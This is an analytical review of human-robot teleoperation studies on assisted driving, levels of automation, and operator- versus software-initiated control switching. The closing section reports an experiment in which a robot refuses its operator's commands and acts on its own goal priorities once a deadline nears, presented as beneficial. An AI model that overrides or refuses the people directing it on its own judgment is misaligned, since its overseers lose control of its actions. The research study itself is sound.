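A telepresence robot carries a camera and a screen so that someone elsewhere can drive it around a building during a video call. *Assisted Driving of a Mobile Remote Presence System* (Takayama, Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, 2011) tested whether software could help people drive one without hitting things. The software simulates each command before the robot carries it out. If the command would cause a collision, the software looks for a safe one within 20 degrees of the direction the driver wanted. If it finds none, the robot doesn't move.

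Twenty-four adults who had never used the robot drove it over the internet from their homes or offices. After some practice, each completed an obstacle course once with assistance and once without, and half had the assistance first. With assistance, they hit 1.08 obstacles on average instead of 3.46, but they took 199.4 seconds instead of 135.0.

Part of the delay came from the robot stalling. When a driver could not free it within 30 seconds, the experimenter moved it by hand. Subtracting 30 seconds for each of these stalls reduces the extra time from 64 to 38 seconds. This implies that such stalls happened nearly once per assisted run and caused about 40% of the delay. The assistance did not prevent every collision, because the laser scanned only one horizontal plane and could miss tabletops, chairs and feet.

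The value of the assistance depends on how heavily collisions are penalized. With the ten-second penalty that Chiou and colleagues used, the assisted runs score about 210 seconds and the unassisted ones about 170, so driving without help is better. Assistance is better only if the penalty is more than about 27 seconds per collision. A bump against an office wall may warrant less than that, but a collision with a frail person would warrant far more.

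The drivers' times also differed greatly. Those who did better on a test of mentally rotating shapes took 147.8 seconds on average, and the others took 190.2. Drivers who believed more strongly that they control what happens to them took 79 seconds longer than those who believed it less, a bigger difference than the assistance made.

When Takayama and colleagues analysed these traits together with the assistance, the assistance no longer had a significant effect on time or collisions. They concluded that human traits can outweigh the effect of the software. But the first analysis compared each driver with themselves, so differences in ability between drivers cannot explain its result. The second analysis had 41 residual degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent data remains for estimating chance variation. That is too many for a comparison within 24 drivers, which suggests that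 the analysis treated two runs by the same driver as if they came from different people. The traits may matter a great deal, but the second analysis is weak evidence that the assistance had no effect.

Newer assistance software does not always slow people down. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) tested users driving a simulated robot by keyboard, either directly or with one of two kinds of assistance. With the paper's new method, they reached the target in 97.3% of trials, had no collisions in the trials analysed, and finished faster than when they drove directly. With the older method, they sometimes paused to work out what the robot was doing. The 2011 delay may therefore have come more from that particular software than from assistance in general, although a simulator leaves out many obstacles that a real sensor can miss.

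Similarly, *CoNav Chair* (2025) found that people in a wheelchair completed a route faster with shared or autonomous control than with manual control. Completion times did not differ significantly between shared and autonomous control. These times exclude nine trials in which the participant stopped before the end.

### Simple and complex tasks

Olatunji, Potenza and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, had 20 people play a caregiver who visits an older person's home through a telepresence robot. A humanoid robot stood in for the resident. At the lower level of autonomy, participants drove the telepresence robot manually and it slowed down near obstacles. At the higher level, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove there.

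Each person did a simple and a complex task at both levels. In the simple task, they found the resident, exchanged greetings and returned to the charger. In the complex task, they did a round of safety checks, such as whether the front door was closed, the kitchen tap was running or anything on the floor could cause a fall.

In the simple task, participants rated their own performance higher with autonomous navigation (4.32 out of 5) than with manual driving (3.74). In the complex task, they rated it higher with manual driving (4.50) than with autonomous navigation (4.16). They also found autonomous navigation less frustrating than manual driving in the simple task and more frustrating in the complex one. Olatunji and colleagues concluded that more autonomy improves performance in simple tasks and less autonomy improves it in complex ones.

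The number of people who finished doesn't support that conclusion. In the simple task, 17 of 20 people completed everything with autonomous navigation and 19 of 20 with manual driving. In the complex task, 11 did so with autonomous navigation and 10 with manual driving. These small differences run in the opposite direction to the ratings, so the reversal is in how well people felt they had done.

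The higher level was also not really fixed, because participants could take over manually at any time. Twelve did, nine of them during the complex task. Some wanted to position the robot more precisely, and others took over because it was stuck, they feared a collision, or they could not tell what it was doing. If someone did more than half of a task by hand, Olatunji and colleagues counted the task as completed at the lower level. The results therefore compare manual driving with a mixture of manual and autonomous driving that each participant chose, and a robot that people could not take over might have done worse in the complex task. The collision counts cannot show which level was safer, because they cover only manual driving, and the robot sometimes hit things when it drove itself.

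Other researchers have found that less autonomy can improve measured performance too, at the price of more work. In 2003, Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Experiments in Human-Robot Teams*, had one operator use three robots to map a building. The operator could control a robot in three ways:

- with a joystick, marking each landmark by hand;
- with turn instructions, such as "left at the next intersection";
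- by marking a region for the robot to explore and map by itself.

They combined these in seven ways and calculated workload from the operator's joystick movements, mouse movements, clicks and switches between robots.

| Control of the three robots | Time to complete the map (seconds) | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Two by turns, one by joystick | 525 | 0.63 |
| Three by turns | 569 | 0.23 |
| One each by region, turns and joystick | 610 | 0.62 |
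| Two by turns, one by region | 675 | 0.20 |
| Two by region, one by turns | 773 | 0.09 |
| Two by region, one by joystick | 775 | 0.59 |
| Three by region | 984 | 0.06 |

Giving turn instructions to all three robots instead of letting them explore by themselves cut the time by 42%. Steering one of the robots with a joystick instead of turn instructions saved only another 44 seconds and nearly tripled the workload. When the other two robots were exploring regions, the joystick saved no time. The operator therefore helped mainly by deciding where the robots should go, and much less by steering them. The averages come from only four people, and results varied most when someone used the joystick, because less experienced users were sometimes overwhelmed.

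The same research group soon found the opposite pattern in another task. In Crandall and colleagues' 23-person test of their predictions, the operator sent three simulated robots to collect goals that were visible on a map. Teams generally finished sooner when more of the robots planned their own routes to a marker instead of relying on turn instructions. These robots had a known destination, whereas in the mapping task they had to decide where to explore and whether two similar junctions were the same place. More autonomy is likely to help when the software is good at the part of the task it takes over from the human.

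The workload figures in these experiments have the same weakness as Idaho's joystick counts. *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, by Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies, reports another early test, in which one experienced operator at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drove a tracked robot over an easy and a hard outdoor course, four times each. On the easy course, he spent 92–99% of the time giving commands when he drove by hand and 26–30% when he used waypoints. On the hard course, the share fell from about 80% to about half. Using waypoints didn't reduce the total time on either course, because he could set a waypoint only within the robot's current view and then had to wait before setting the next.

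He also had to watch the screen throughout every run, because the robot could not detect drops such as kerbs or recognise that cars were moving. Its neglect time was therefore close to zero near these hazards, even when he was giving no commands. A count of his clicks would have made him seem free to do something else at moments when he could not safely look away.

### Performance when the automation fails

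Automation that works well most of the time may leave its operator less prepared for a failure. To test this, a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. A score of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

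| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the human takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus tended to improve routine performance but worsen performance after a breakdown. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Most of these researchers had also worked on the meta-analysis.

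The correlations measure how consistently results rise or fall, so a high correlation can accompany a small difference in performance. They therefore cannot show whether the benefit in routine operation is worth the loss after a failure. Perceived workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not clearly change in four.

The trade-off seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. For a robot, this is the step from marking obstacles on the operator's map to choosing a path around them. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure may rest on very little data.

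Few of the 18 experiments used robots. In one that did, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, participants controlled a simulated robot arm in routine and abnormal situations. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced participants' awareness of the situation. This fits the general pattern, although losing track of a mobile robot's position may cause different problems from losing track of an arm.

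Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off applies to experts in realistic settings. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that results from simple systems cannot reliably predict the behaviour of complex ones, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. If they are right, a designer of rescue robots would need to test how trained crews handle failures rather than rely on the average from laboratory tasks.

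A recent experiment does support the trade-off, though in air traffic control. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave participants either more or less help detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, those who had been getting less help resolved it faster.

Recent robot experiments mostly address a related question, how much a human adds when the robot reaches the limits of its abilities. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), a two-armed robot performed best when it followed preset rules by itself, worse when a human guided parts of the work, and worst under teleoperation, which rarely succeeded. The researchers had calibrated the setting in advance, so the robot faced few surprises. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) also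 reports that errors fell with each increase in automation, although participants felt most in control of their actions at intermediate levels.

Full autonomy did worse in *SAPS* (2026), where the robot used a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into movements. Fourteen people blended their commands with the model's in simulation, and thirteen did so with a real robot arm. The blend succeeded more often than the model alone in both settings, and on the real arm it also succeeded more often than teleoperation. People had to intervene for less than half of the task time. Unlike the construction robot's rules, this model made enough mistakes for human corrections to be worth the effort.

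The human's contribution also depends on whether the robot detects its own failures. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot used a large language model to plan how to collect rubbish. When it worked alone, it sometimes dropped an object without detecting the drop and kept searching for the object, and it often got stuck in such loops before delivering anything. Another version asked a person for help when it detected a failure. At the easier of two difficulty levels, it did about as well as full teleoperation, and some participants said it was less tiring, but its performance dropped at the harder level.

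## Experiments in which the operator or the software switches levels during the task

An operator who can change the level of autonomy during a run can use the robot's planner where it works well and drive by hand where it doesn't. How much this helps depends on when the switches happen and how much time and attention they take. Manolis Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham studied this in a series of experiments with a single mobile robot. At first only the operator could switch levels, and in later experiments the software could too.

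### Switching by the operator

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, had 24 people drive a simulated wheeled robot through an 11-by-13.5-metre maze and back. Each person did this once with only the joystick, once with only waypoints, and once with a button for switching between the two. The researchers rotated the order of the modes and obtained usable data from 23 people. The maze had a single route and everyone had a complete map, so differences in how people explore could not affect the results.

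Each level of autonomy was harder to use in a different part of the maze. In one part, the simulator added random noise to the laser scanner's readings, which made it harder for the software to locate the robot and avoid obstacles. In another, the experimenter gave the operator ten cards with pairs of rotated shapes, which the operator had to prioritize over driving. The robot passed through both areas on the way out and on the way back.

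| Average per run | Joystick only | Waypoints only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Time for one set of cards (seconds) | 41.7 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Operators were faster when they could switch levels than with either level alone, but only 16 seconds (less than 4%) faster than with the joystick. They had about as few collisions as with waypoints. More than half of the difference in the combined score came from the penalty for collisions. In the recordings, most joystick collisions happened when people tried to drive and answer the cards at the same time. With the button, they could set a waypoint and look away from the robot.

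The course favoured switching because the two trouble spots never overlapped, so at least one level of autonomy always worked normally. The participants had also met both the noise and the cards in training. Under these conditions, they recognised when to switch, and the effort of switching did not cancel out the benefit. In a real building, dust might blind the scanner just as someone calls the operator on the radio, and switching would then help less.

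Choosing the level took some effort. Participants rated the workload higher when they could switch levels than when they used only waypoints, but lower than when they used only the joystick. They called switching "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many preferred it. Answering a set of cards took 33.2 seconds without a robot and at least six seconds longer in every mode with one, so even a robot that was driving itself seems to have taken up some of the participants' attention.

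Operators also switched for reasons other than performance, according to *Human-Initiative Variable Autonomy*, a companion analysis of the same experiment. Some kept returning to a preferred level. Others switched because they expected trouble, for example when noise started to appear in the sensor readings. People who switched more often did not perform better or worse. An operator's choice of level is thus an imperfect guide to which level works best, but the researchers then used these choices to tune their software.

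### Software that switches when the robot is too slow

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou and colleagues tried to help operators who are too busy to switch the level of autonomy. They added software that compares the robot's speed with the speed it should have, and switches the level if the robot stays too slow for too long.

The ideal speed comes from a second path planner that runs in the background. It receives the robot's position, its goal and a map of the building, but no information about obstacles that are missing from the map. It therefore assumes ideal conditions and calculates how fast the robot should be moving. The raw error is

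e = ideal speed − actual speed.

The robot can drive at up to 0.4 metres per second, but it cannot change speed by more than 0.1 metres per second at a time. The largest possible error is therefore 0.1, which occurs when the robot is standing still but should be moving.

Since a robot often slows down briefly for good reasons, the software smooths the error. Each new measurement has a weight of 6%, and the previous smoothed value has a weight of 94%:

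new smoothed error = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old smoothed error.

The original version switched levels whenever the smoothed error exceeded 0.07 metres per second, regardless of who was driving. Chiou and colleagues chose the 6% weight and the threshold by replaying the 2016 runs in which operators could switch. They tried many combinations of values and kept the one whose switches best matched the operators' own. According to the journal version of the paper, they counted a software switch more than five seconds from any human switch as a false alarm and penalised it.

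Suppose the robot has been driving perfectly, so the smoothed error is zero, and the operator then stops it to answer the cards. The raw error jumps to 0.1 and stays there, while the smoothed error rises gradually:

| Measurements since the robot stopped | Smoothed error (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.046 |
| 15 | 0.060 |
| 19 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.071 |

If the robot stops, the software switches to autonomy at the 20th measurement. If the operator instead resumes driving at the ideal speed after ten measurements, the smoothed error falls from 0.046 to 0.034 over the next five. If the robot then stops again, the switch comes after 13 measurements instead of 20, because the smoothed error still includes part of the earlier stop. Several short pauses can therefore trigger a switch even if each is too short to do so alone. A robot that is always 0.06 metres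 per second too slow never triggers one.

In a small pilot experiment, this version switched so often that it was intrusive and impractical. Its weakness is that very different situations produce the same error. For example, a robot makes no progress towards its goal whether the operator has abandoned it or is reversing it out of a corner. Switching to autonomy would help in the first case but could cause a collision in the second.

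Chiou and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. The software rates the smoothed error as small, medium or large, and switches levels only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing.

With the published settings, an error of 0.07 belongs to "medium" with a strength of 0.67 and to "large" with 0.25, so the software doesn't switch. "Large" becomes the stronger category at about 0.074, so the stationary robot in the example would trigger a switch at the 22nd measurement instead of the 20th. This delay is small, so the exception for reversing probably did more to reduce unwanted switches than the fuzzy categories did. The software also restarts its average after every switch and can't switch again for a couple of seconds.

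### The experiment in simulation

Sixteen participants from the 2016 experiment came back to test the new software in the same maze, with the same noise and the same kind of cards. Each did one run under mixed-initiative control and one under robot-initiative control, in which only the software could switch levels. Whenever the software switched, the operator heard an aircraft's engine-failure alarm and a synthetic voice announcing the new level. For human-initiative control, Chiou and colleagues used the same people's runs from 2016.

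| Average per run | Human-initiative (2016 runs) | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time (seconds) | 418.5 | 374.2 | 392.3 |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Time for one set of cards (seconds) | 40.0 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches between levels | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

Participants were 44 seconds faster with mixed-initiative control than with human-initiative control, and their workload was much lower. But the human-initiative runs took place seven months earlier. When the participants returned, they had already driven this maze in three modes, and they then received another 20 to 30 minutes of training. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to practice. Practice at rotating shapes may also explain why they answered the cards faster, though the reason could instead be that they were able to leave the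 robot alone.

Practice seems to have contributed to the improvement, because the software rarely switched levels. Under mixed-initiative control, it made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four of the 16 participants it made none. If the software's switches explained the whole improvement, each would have saved about 34 seconds, or 9% of a run. The software could also have helped without switching, by letting operators relax. One participant said that even a completely neglected robot would "at least" do something meaningful. Chiou and colleagues did not report separate times for the four participants for whom the software never switched. Those times would have been a useful check, because these participants had in effect repeated the human-initiative run with more practice and with software ready to step in.

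Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2019) later studied the effects of practice in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) prevented practice from carrying over between conditions by testing each of three kinds of automated intervention for a two-armed robot on a separate group. Each group had only ten people, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect.

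The comparison between mixed-initiative and robot-initiative control is fairer, since participants did both in the same round of testing and the researchers varied the order. Runs were 18 seconds faster when operators could switch levels as well as the software, but workload rose from 28.9 to 33.2. The software completed the course with about three switches, so many of the operators' switches may have been unnecessary. Operators who had switched often in 2016 did so again under mixed-initiative control, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two counts, so the software seems to have changed their habits very little.

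Under both mixed-initiative and robot-initiative control, runs with a larger share of time in autonomy tended to have worse combined scores, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.53 respectively. The planner may have stayed in control too long in the noisy area, or it may have been in control longer because the robot was already having difficulties there.

### The experiment with a real robot

Chiou and colleagues then tested 12 volunteers, eight of whom had taken part in the simulation, with a real robot on one floor of a university building. Each volunteer did one run with teleoperation, one with human-initiative control and one with mixed-initiative control, and the researchers rotated the order, so a seven-month gap could no longer distort the comparison.

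The operator had to take the robot to three areas and stop in the centre of each, where the camera could show a stuffed animal and a hazard sign. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, the operator had to sketch the victim, the hazard and the robot's route on a paper floor plan, a task similar to what real rescue teams ask their operators to do.

The difficulties were less controlled than in the maze. A box that was not on the map narrowed the entrance to an office, where the planner tended to slow down or get stuck. Shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the video and the operator's commands.

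Runs took 327.9 seconds on average under human-initiative control, 349.5 under mixed-initiative control and 366.3 with teleoperation. Human-initiative control was 38 seconds, or about 10%, faster than teleoperation, a clearer advantage than in the 2016 maze. Collisions were rare in all three modes. Workload was 25.9 under human-initiative control, 29.9 under mixed-initiative control and 38.9 with teleoperation.

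Completion time under mixed-initiative control did not differ significantly from that in either of the other modes. This doesn't rule out an effect of the software, because an experiment with 12 people could easily have missed a real difference of 20 seconds. But the large advantage found in the simulation did not recur, and the average difference was in the opposite direction. Together with the effect of practice, this leaves little support for the idea that adding the software helps a trained operator who can already switch freely.

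### Conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to what they call conflict for control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly undo each other's level changes. It arose mainly when operators did something the software was not designed to handle.

The operators only had to stop in the centre of each area, but some drove closer to a hazard sign to read it or to see it in better light. The software's target was still the centre, so if the robot stood in front of the sign, the error grew until the software switched to autonomy and the planner started driving the robot back. The operator then pressed the button to regain control and finish reading. The software waited a couple of seconds after each switch, but reading a sign could take longer, so the error could build up again and trigger another switch.

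The box caused a different problem because the ideal planner did not account for it and modelled the robot as driving through the entrance at normal speed. When an operator slowed down to squeeze past the box, the software could classify this as poor performance and give control to a navigation system that was likely to get stuck in the same place. Switching would help only if the navigation system were faster than the operator, and the software never estimated that.

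The switch counts fit this explanation. Runs averaged 15.1 switches under mixed-initiative control and 9.1 under human-initiative control, where only the operator could switch. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1, so operators made 11.7, or 2.6 more than under human-initiative control. That is about three extra operator switches for every four by the software, roughly the number expected if operators reversed most of its decisions. However, averages cannot show which switch followed which.

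Runs with more software switches also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down. But the software switches when a robot is slow, so slower operators would trigger more switches even if the switches did no harm. Chiou and colleagues mention both explanations, and the experiment can't separate them.

Many participants said they generally trusted the software because some of its switches made sense, but they also felt that it restricted their driving and was sometimes intrusive. Others considered it unnecessary because pressing the button themselves was easy enough. Chiou and colleagues later used the same software in a study of trust.

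The design deferred no more to an operator's deliberate choice than to an operator's silence. A stationary robot produces the same error whether its operator is sketching on the floor plan or reading a sign, but a takeover by the software helps an operator who is sketching and interrupts one who is reading. The operator and the software had equal authority over the level, so neither could end their disagreement. The software could have waited longer before switching again whenever an operator reversed its decision, but then it could not have helped if that operator became distracted soon afterwards.

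Chiou and colleagues argue that mixed-initiative control is useful even if it is no faster, because the software can still switch levels when the operator can't. Neither of their experiments tested this, since all their operators were present and able to press the button.

### Attempts to reduce the conflict

Better information about the operator might let the software tell these situations apart. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022) added estimates of whether the operator is paying attention and where they want to go. An operator who is looking at the robot and heading for a new destination probably doesn't need help, even if the robot is making no progress towards the old one.

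In a test with 13 people, conflicts fell from an average of 9.92 per run with the older switcher to 4.77 with the new one. Collisions and switches also fell, but runs were not significantly faster. The p-value printed for the reduction in collisions, 0.23, is probably a misprint for 0.023, which matches the reported test statistic. A value of 0.23 would mean that the reduction could easily be due to chance.

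Chiou and colleagues had also suggested that the operator and the software could negotiate instead of overriding each other. An operator could refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre, and the software could insist in a critical situation. Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) developed this approach in *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*. Negotiation suits an operator who has paused to read a sign, who can refuse and so signal that the pause is deliberate. It is less suitable for a busy operator, because responding to a proposal adds to the workload, and the software still needs a rule for when nobody replies. The Idaho robot had the same problem once it had to ask permission to free itself.

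A third approach is to switch before the robot gets into trouble. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, divided the robot's planned path into sections according to the difficulties in each, such as laser noise or uneven ground. From earlier simulations, they calculated a score for each difficulty under manual control and under autonomy. The score, which they call robot health, combines several signs of trouble. When the robot entered a section, the software selected the level with the higher expected score. The operator could override it at any time.

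One experiment compared predictive software with the switcher that Chiou and colleagues had built. Fourteen people provided usable data on a simulated course, and seven started with each version. The experimenter counted a conflict whenever an operator reversed the software's change of level within two seconds, and the operators also reported conflicts aloud.

| Average per run | Older switcher | Predictive switcher |
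|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 170.9 | 177.8 |
| Share of time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on the secondary task (seconds) | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 50.0 | 46.7 |

The predictive software reduced the conflicts counted by the experimenter by about two thirds. Nine people preferred it, one preferred the older version, and four saw no difference. Completion time, workload and the robot's average health did not differ significantly, although the new software was supposed to improve average health. Operators took longer to respond to the secondary task, probably because they spent more time driving by hand. Ramesh and colleagues had told them to give the robot priority, the opposite of the instruction in the Birmingham maze.

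The comparison gave the predictive version an advantage, because the researchers had labelled the difficulty of each part of the course by hand, while the older switcher had to wait for the robot to slow down. In an unfamiliar building, a robot would have to recognise difficulties with its own sensors, and its mistakes could bring back some of the conflicts. The experimenter also set all the waypoints in advance, so the operators had less reason to explore, and exploring had caused much of the trouble in the real building.

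The participant who preferred the older software said that it made "silly mistakes" that were easy to spot, whereas the predictive version might make "smarter mistakes" that were harder to detect. If so, conflicts could fall either because the software is right more often or because operators miss more of its mistakes. To tell which, experimenters would have to record whether each accepted switch helped.

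Both the 2022 and the 2023 designs cut conflicts by at least half without making runs significantly faster. Conflict may therefore have slowed the runs less than Chiou and colleagues thought, though both experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Both compared a new mixed-initiative system with the old one, so they show that software can interfere less, but not that mixed-initiative control is better than leaving the switching to the operator.

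### Newer work on who should switch

*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of controlling a simulated telepresence robot that could drive itself. In one, the operator pressed a button to take over completely. In the other, called shared control, the robot kept driving while the operator's joystick movements changed its path, so the operator didn't need to switch. In two studies with 20 people each, the two methods were about equally efficient, and shared control did not significantly reduce workload.

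The robot-arm experiments in *SAPS* gave broadly similar results. They tested several ways of combining a person's commands with those of a pretrained model, and all of them did better than the model alone. Letting a person correct the model may matter more than exactly how the corrections are combined with its commands, at least when the model makes many mistakes.

Software can also learn from how people use it. A joystick has too few directions to control every movement of a robot arm at once, so users normally have to switch between sets of movements. In *LAMS* (2025), a large language model makes these switches and improves its rules as a person repeats a task. The user stays in direct control, so the level of autonomy doesn't change. In a study with ten people, by the third attempt the system did significantly better than both a standard method with fixed groups of movements and a method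 that switched at set points in the task. A version that could not learn was not significantly better than switching at set points. The Birmingham switcher kept the same rules however often people overruled it, but a mobile robot could use similar learning to stop making a switch that its operator keeps reversing.

In the more theoretical *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) argue that the value of human intervention depends on how and when it happens and on how engaged the operator is. They include these factors when calculating what the system should do. In principle, the software could then distinguish an operator who is reading a sign from one who has turned away, provided that it can measure engagement reliably.

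The most direct recent comparison of who should switch is *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (Arie, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2025), which tested human-initiative and robot-initiative control in a simulated office but did not test mixed-initiative control. Participants either drove the robot directly or monitored it while it drove itself, and they also did a secondary task. Robot-initiative control was more efficient and had a lower workload, as in the Birmingham simulation. This makes it more plausible that practice was not the only reason for the earlier result.

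However, Arie and colleagues found that participants felt less aware of the situation when the software did the switching. An operator who decides to take over has usually looked at the robot and seen a reason to. When the software hands over control, the operator may still have to find out where the robot is and what has gone wrong. This may take only a moment in a familiar office, but in a collapsed building it could use up much of the time that robot-initiative control had saved.

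## Experiments in which the robot may act against the operator's commands

The switching software in the Birmingham experiments reacted only to how slowly the robot was moving. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009) gave a robot several goals, only one of which was to obey its operator. When another goal became more pressing, the robot acted without orders and could refuse commands that interfered with that goal.

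### The planetary survey

Ten Indiana University students with no robotics experience each led a team surveying the surface of an imaginary planet. The student had to measure as many rocks as possible, and the robot had to send the results to a spacecraft in orbit. Each run lasted four minutes. The run failed if the transmission was not complete by then, however many rocks the student had measured.

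The "rocks" were boxes in a room of about 5 by 6 metres. Each contained a two-digit multiplication problem, which the student solved with pencil and paper. In the story, the planet's electromagnetic field disturbed the signal, and the robot could measure the disturbance only where it stood. The student therefore had to steer the robot with spoken commands such as "turn right" and "take a reading" to find a good spot to transmit from. The transmission took 15 seconds.

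The robot existed only in a simulator and appeared on a large screen as a simple shape. The researchers led the students to believe it was a real robot in an identical room elsewhere. A hidden assistant typed in whatever the students said, so that they could not mistake speech recognition errors for refusals.

Each student did three runs with an obedient robot and three with an autonomous one, in counterbalanced order. The researchers told the students only that the experiment compared two control systems with similar functions. The obedient robot did nothing without an order. The autonomous robot started looking for a good spot after 150 seconds if it was not already at one, and started the transmission after 195 seconds if the student had not done so. It announced each change of goal, and when it refused a command, it apologised and gave the reason.

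### How the robot chose between obeying and acting

The robot pursues the goal with the highest priority, where

priority = importance × urgency.

Importance is the expected benefit of the goal minus its costs, both those so far and those still to come. Urgency rises in a straight line as the deadline approaches:

urgency = u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × t/T,

where t is the time since the robot adopted the goal, T is the time allowed for it, and u₀ and u₁ are the urgency at the start and at the deadline. Schermerhorn and Scheutz kept the importance of every goal constant and gave obedience a constant urgency. The priority of obeying therefore stayed the same throughout a run, while the priorities of finding a spot and transmitting kept rising.

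Take an example with made-up values, in which obeying and transmitting both have an importance of 10. Obeying has a constant urgency of 0.5, so its priority is always 5. The urgency of transmitting rises from 0 to 0.8 over 200 seconds, so its priority after t seconds is

10 × 0.8 × t/200 = 0.04t.

The priority of transmitting reaches 5 after 125 seconds, and the robot then stops waiting for orders. If transmitting had an importance of 20, the robot would stop waiting after about 63 seconds. If it had an importance of 6, its priority would peak at 4.8, and the robot would wait for orders until time ran out.

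With the paper's settings, obeying has a priority of 600. The priority of transmitting exceeds this after about 196 seconds, as intended, but the priority of finding a spot exceeds it only after about 190 seconds, not the intended 150. The paper gives finding a spot a cost of 400. A cost of 40 would reduce the time to about 152 seconds, so the 400 may be a misprint.

The rule depends only on the clock. The robot does not estimate how likely the student is to act in time or whether a particular command makes sense, although both would affect the expected loss from deferring to the student. It overrules a student who was about to send the data just as readily as one who has forgotten. In this task, overruling a student unnecessarily does little harm, because sending the data slightly early loses at most a rock or two.

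### Results

| Average per student | Obedient robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions (out of 3) | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Measurements attempted | 10.1 | 8.9 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Rating: helpful | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Rating: made its own decisions | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Rating: disobeyed commands | 4.7 | 4.6 |
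| Rating: cooperative | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Rating: acted like a team member | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Rating: easy to interact with | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Rating: annoying | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The ratings are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

The autonomous robot transmitted the data in 87% of runs and the obedient one in 27%. Even with ten people, this difference is far too large and consistent to be due to chance. The robot announced the remaining time every 30 seconds, so the students who failed to transmit had heard several reminders. In this task, at least, a robot that acted on its own was much more useful than one that only told its busy leader how much time was left.

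The evidence that students also measured rocks better is weak. They got one more answer right with the autonomous robot, which Schermerhorn and Scheutz call marginally significant (p = 0.08). But they also attempted 1.2 fewer measurements, and the test statistic for that decrease is just as large. Schermerhorn and Scheutz treat the decrease as no difference because they used one-sided tests, which can detect a change in only one direction. Two-sided tests would give both results a p-value of about 0.17.

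Schermerhorn and Scheutz inferred that the autonomous robot left students more attention for the arithmetic, because students gave it about a third fewer commands and made fewer mistakes. They did not use a workload questionnaire, and the number of commands, like the joystick counts in earlier experiments, can fall without the leader being able to relax.

Students clearly noticed the autonomous robot's independence, but they rated the two robots almost the same for disobedience, even though nine of the ten gave the autonomous robot at least one command that it refused. Schermerhorn and Scheutz concluded that people can set aside a wish to be obeyed when the team benefits. The obedient robot's rating of 4.7 for disobedience suggests another possible reason. The researchers hadn't told the students which phrases the robots could process, so a command that either robot failed to understand may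 have looked like disobedience.

The apologies and announcements may also have helped to avoid the kind of struggle for control that the Idaho robot's get-unstuck manoeuvre caused.

The students also rated the autonomous robot as more cooperative, easier to interact with and less annoying, but none of these three differences was statistically significant, even with the one-directional tests. The differences in helpfulness and in acting like a team member were clearer.

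### Acting without orders and refusing orders

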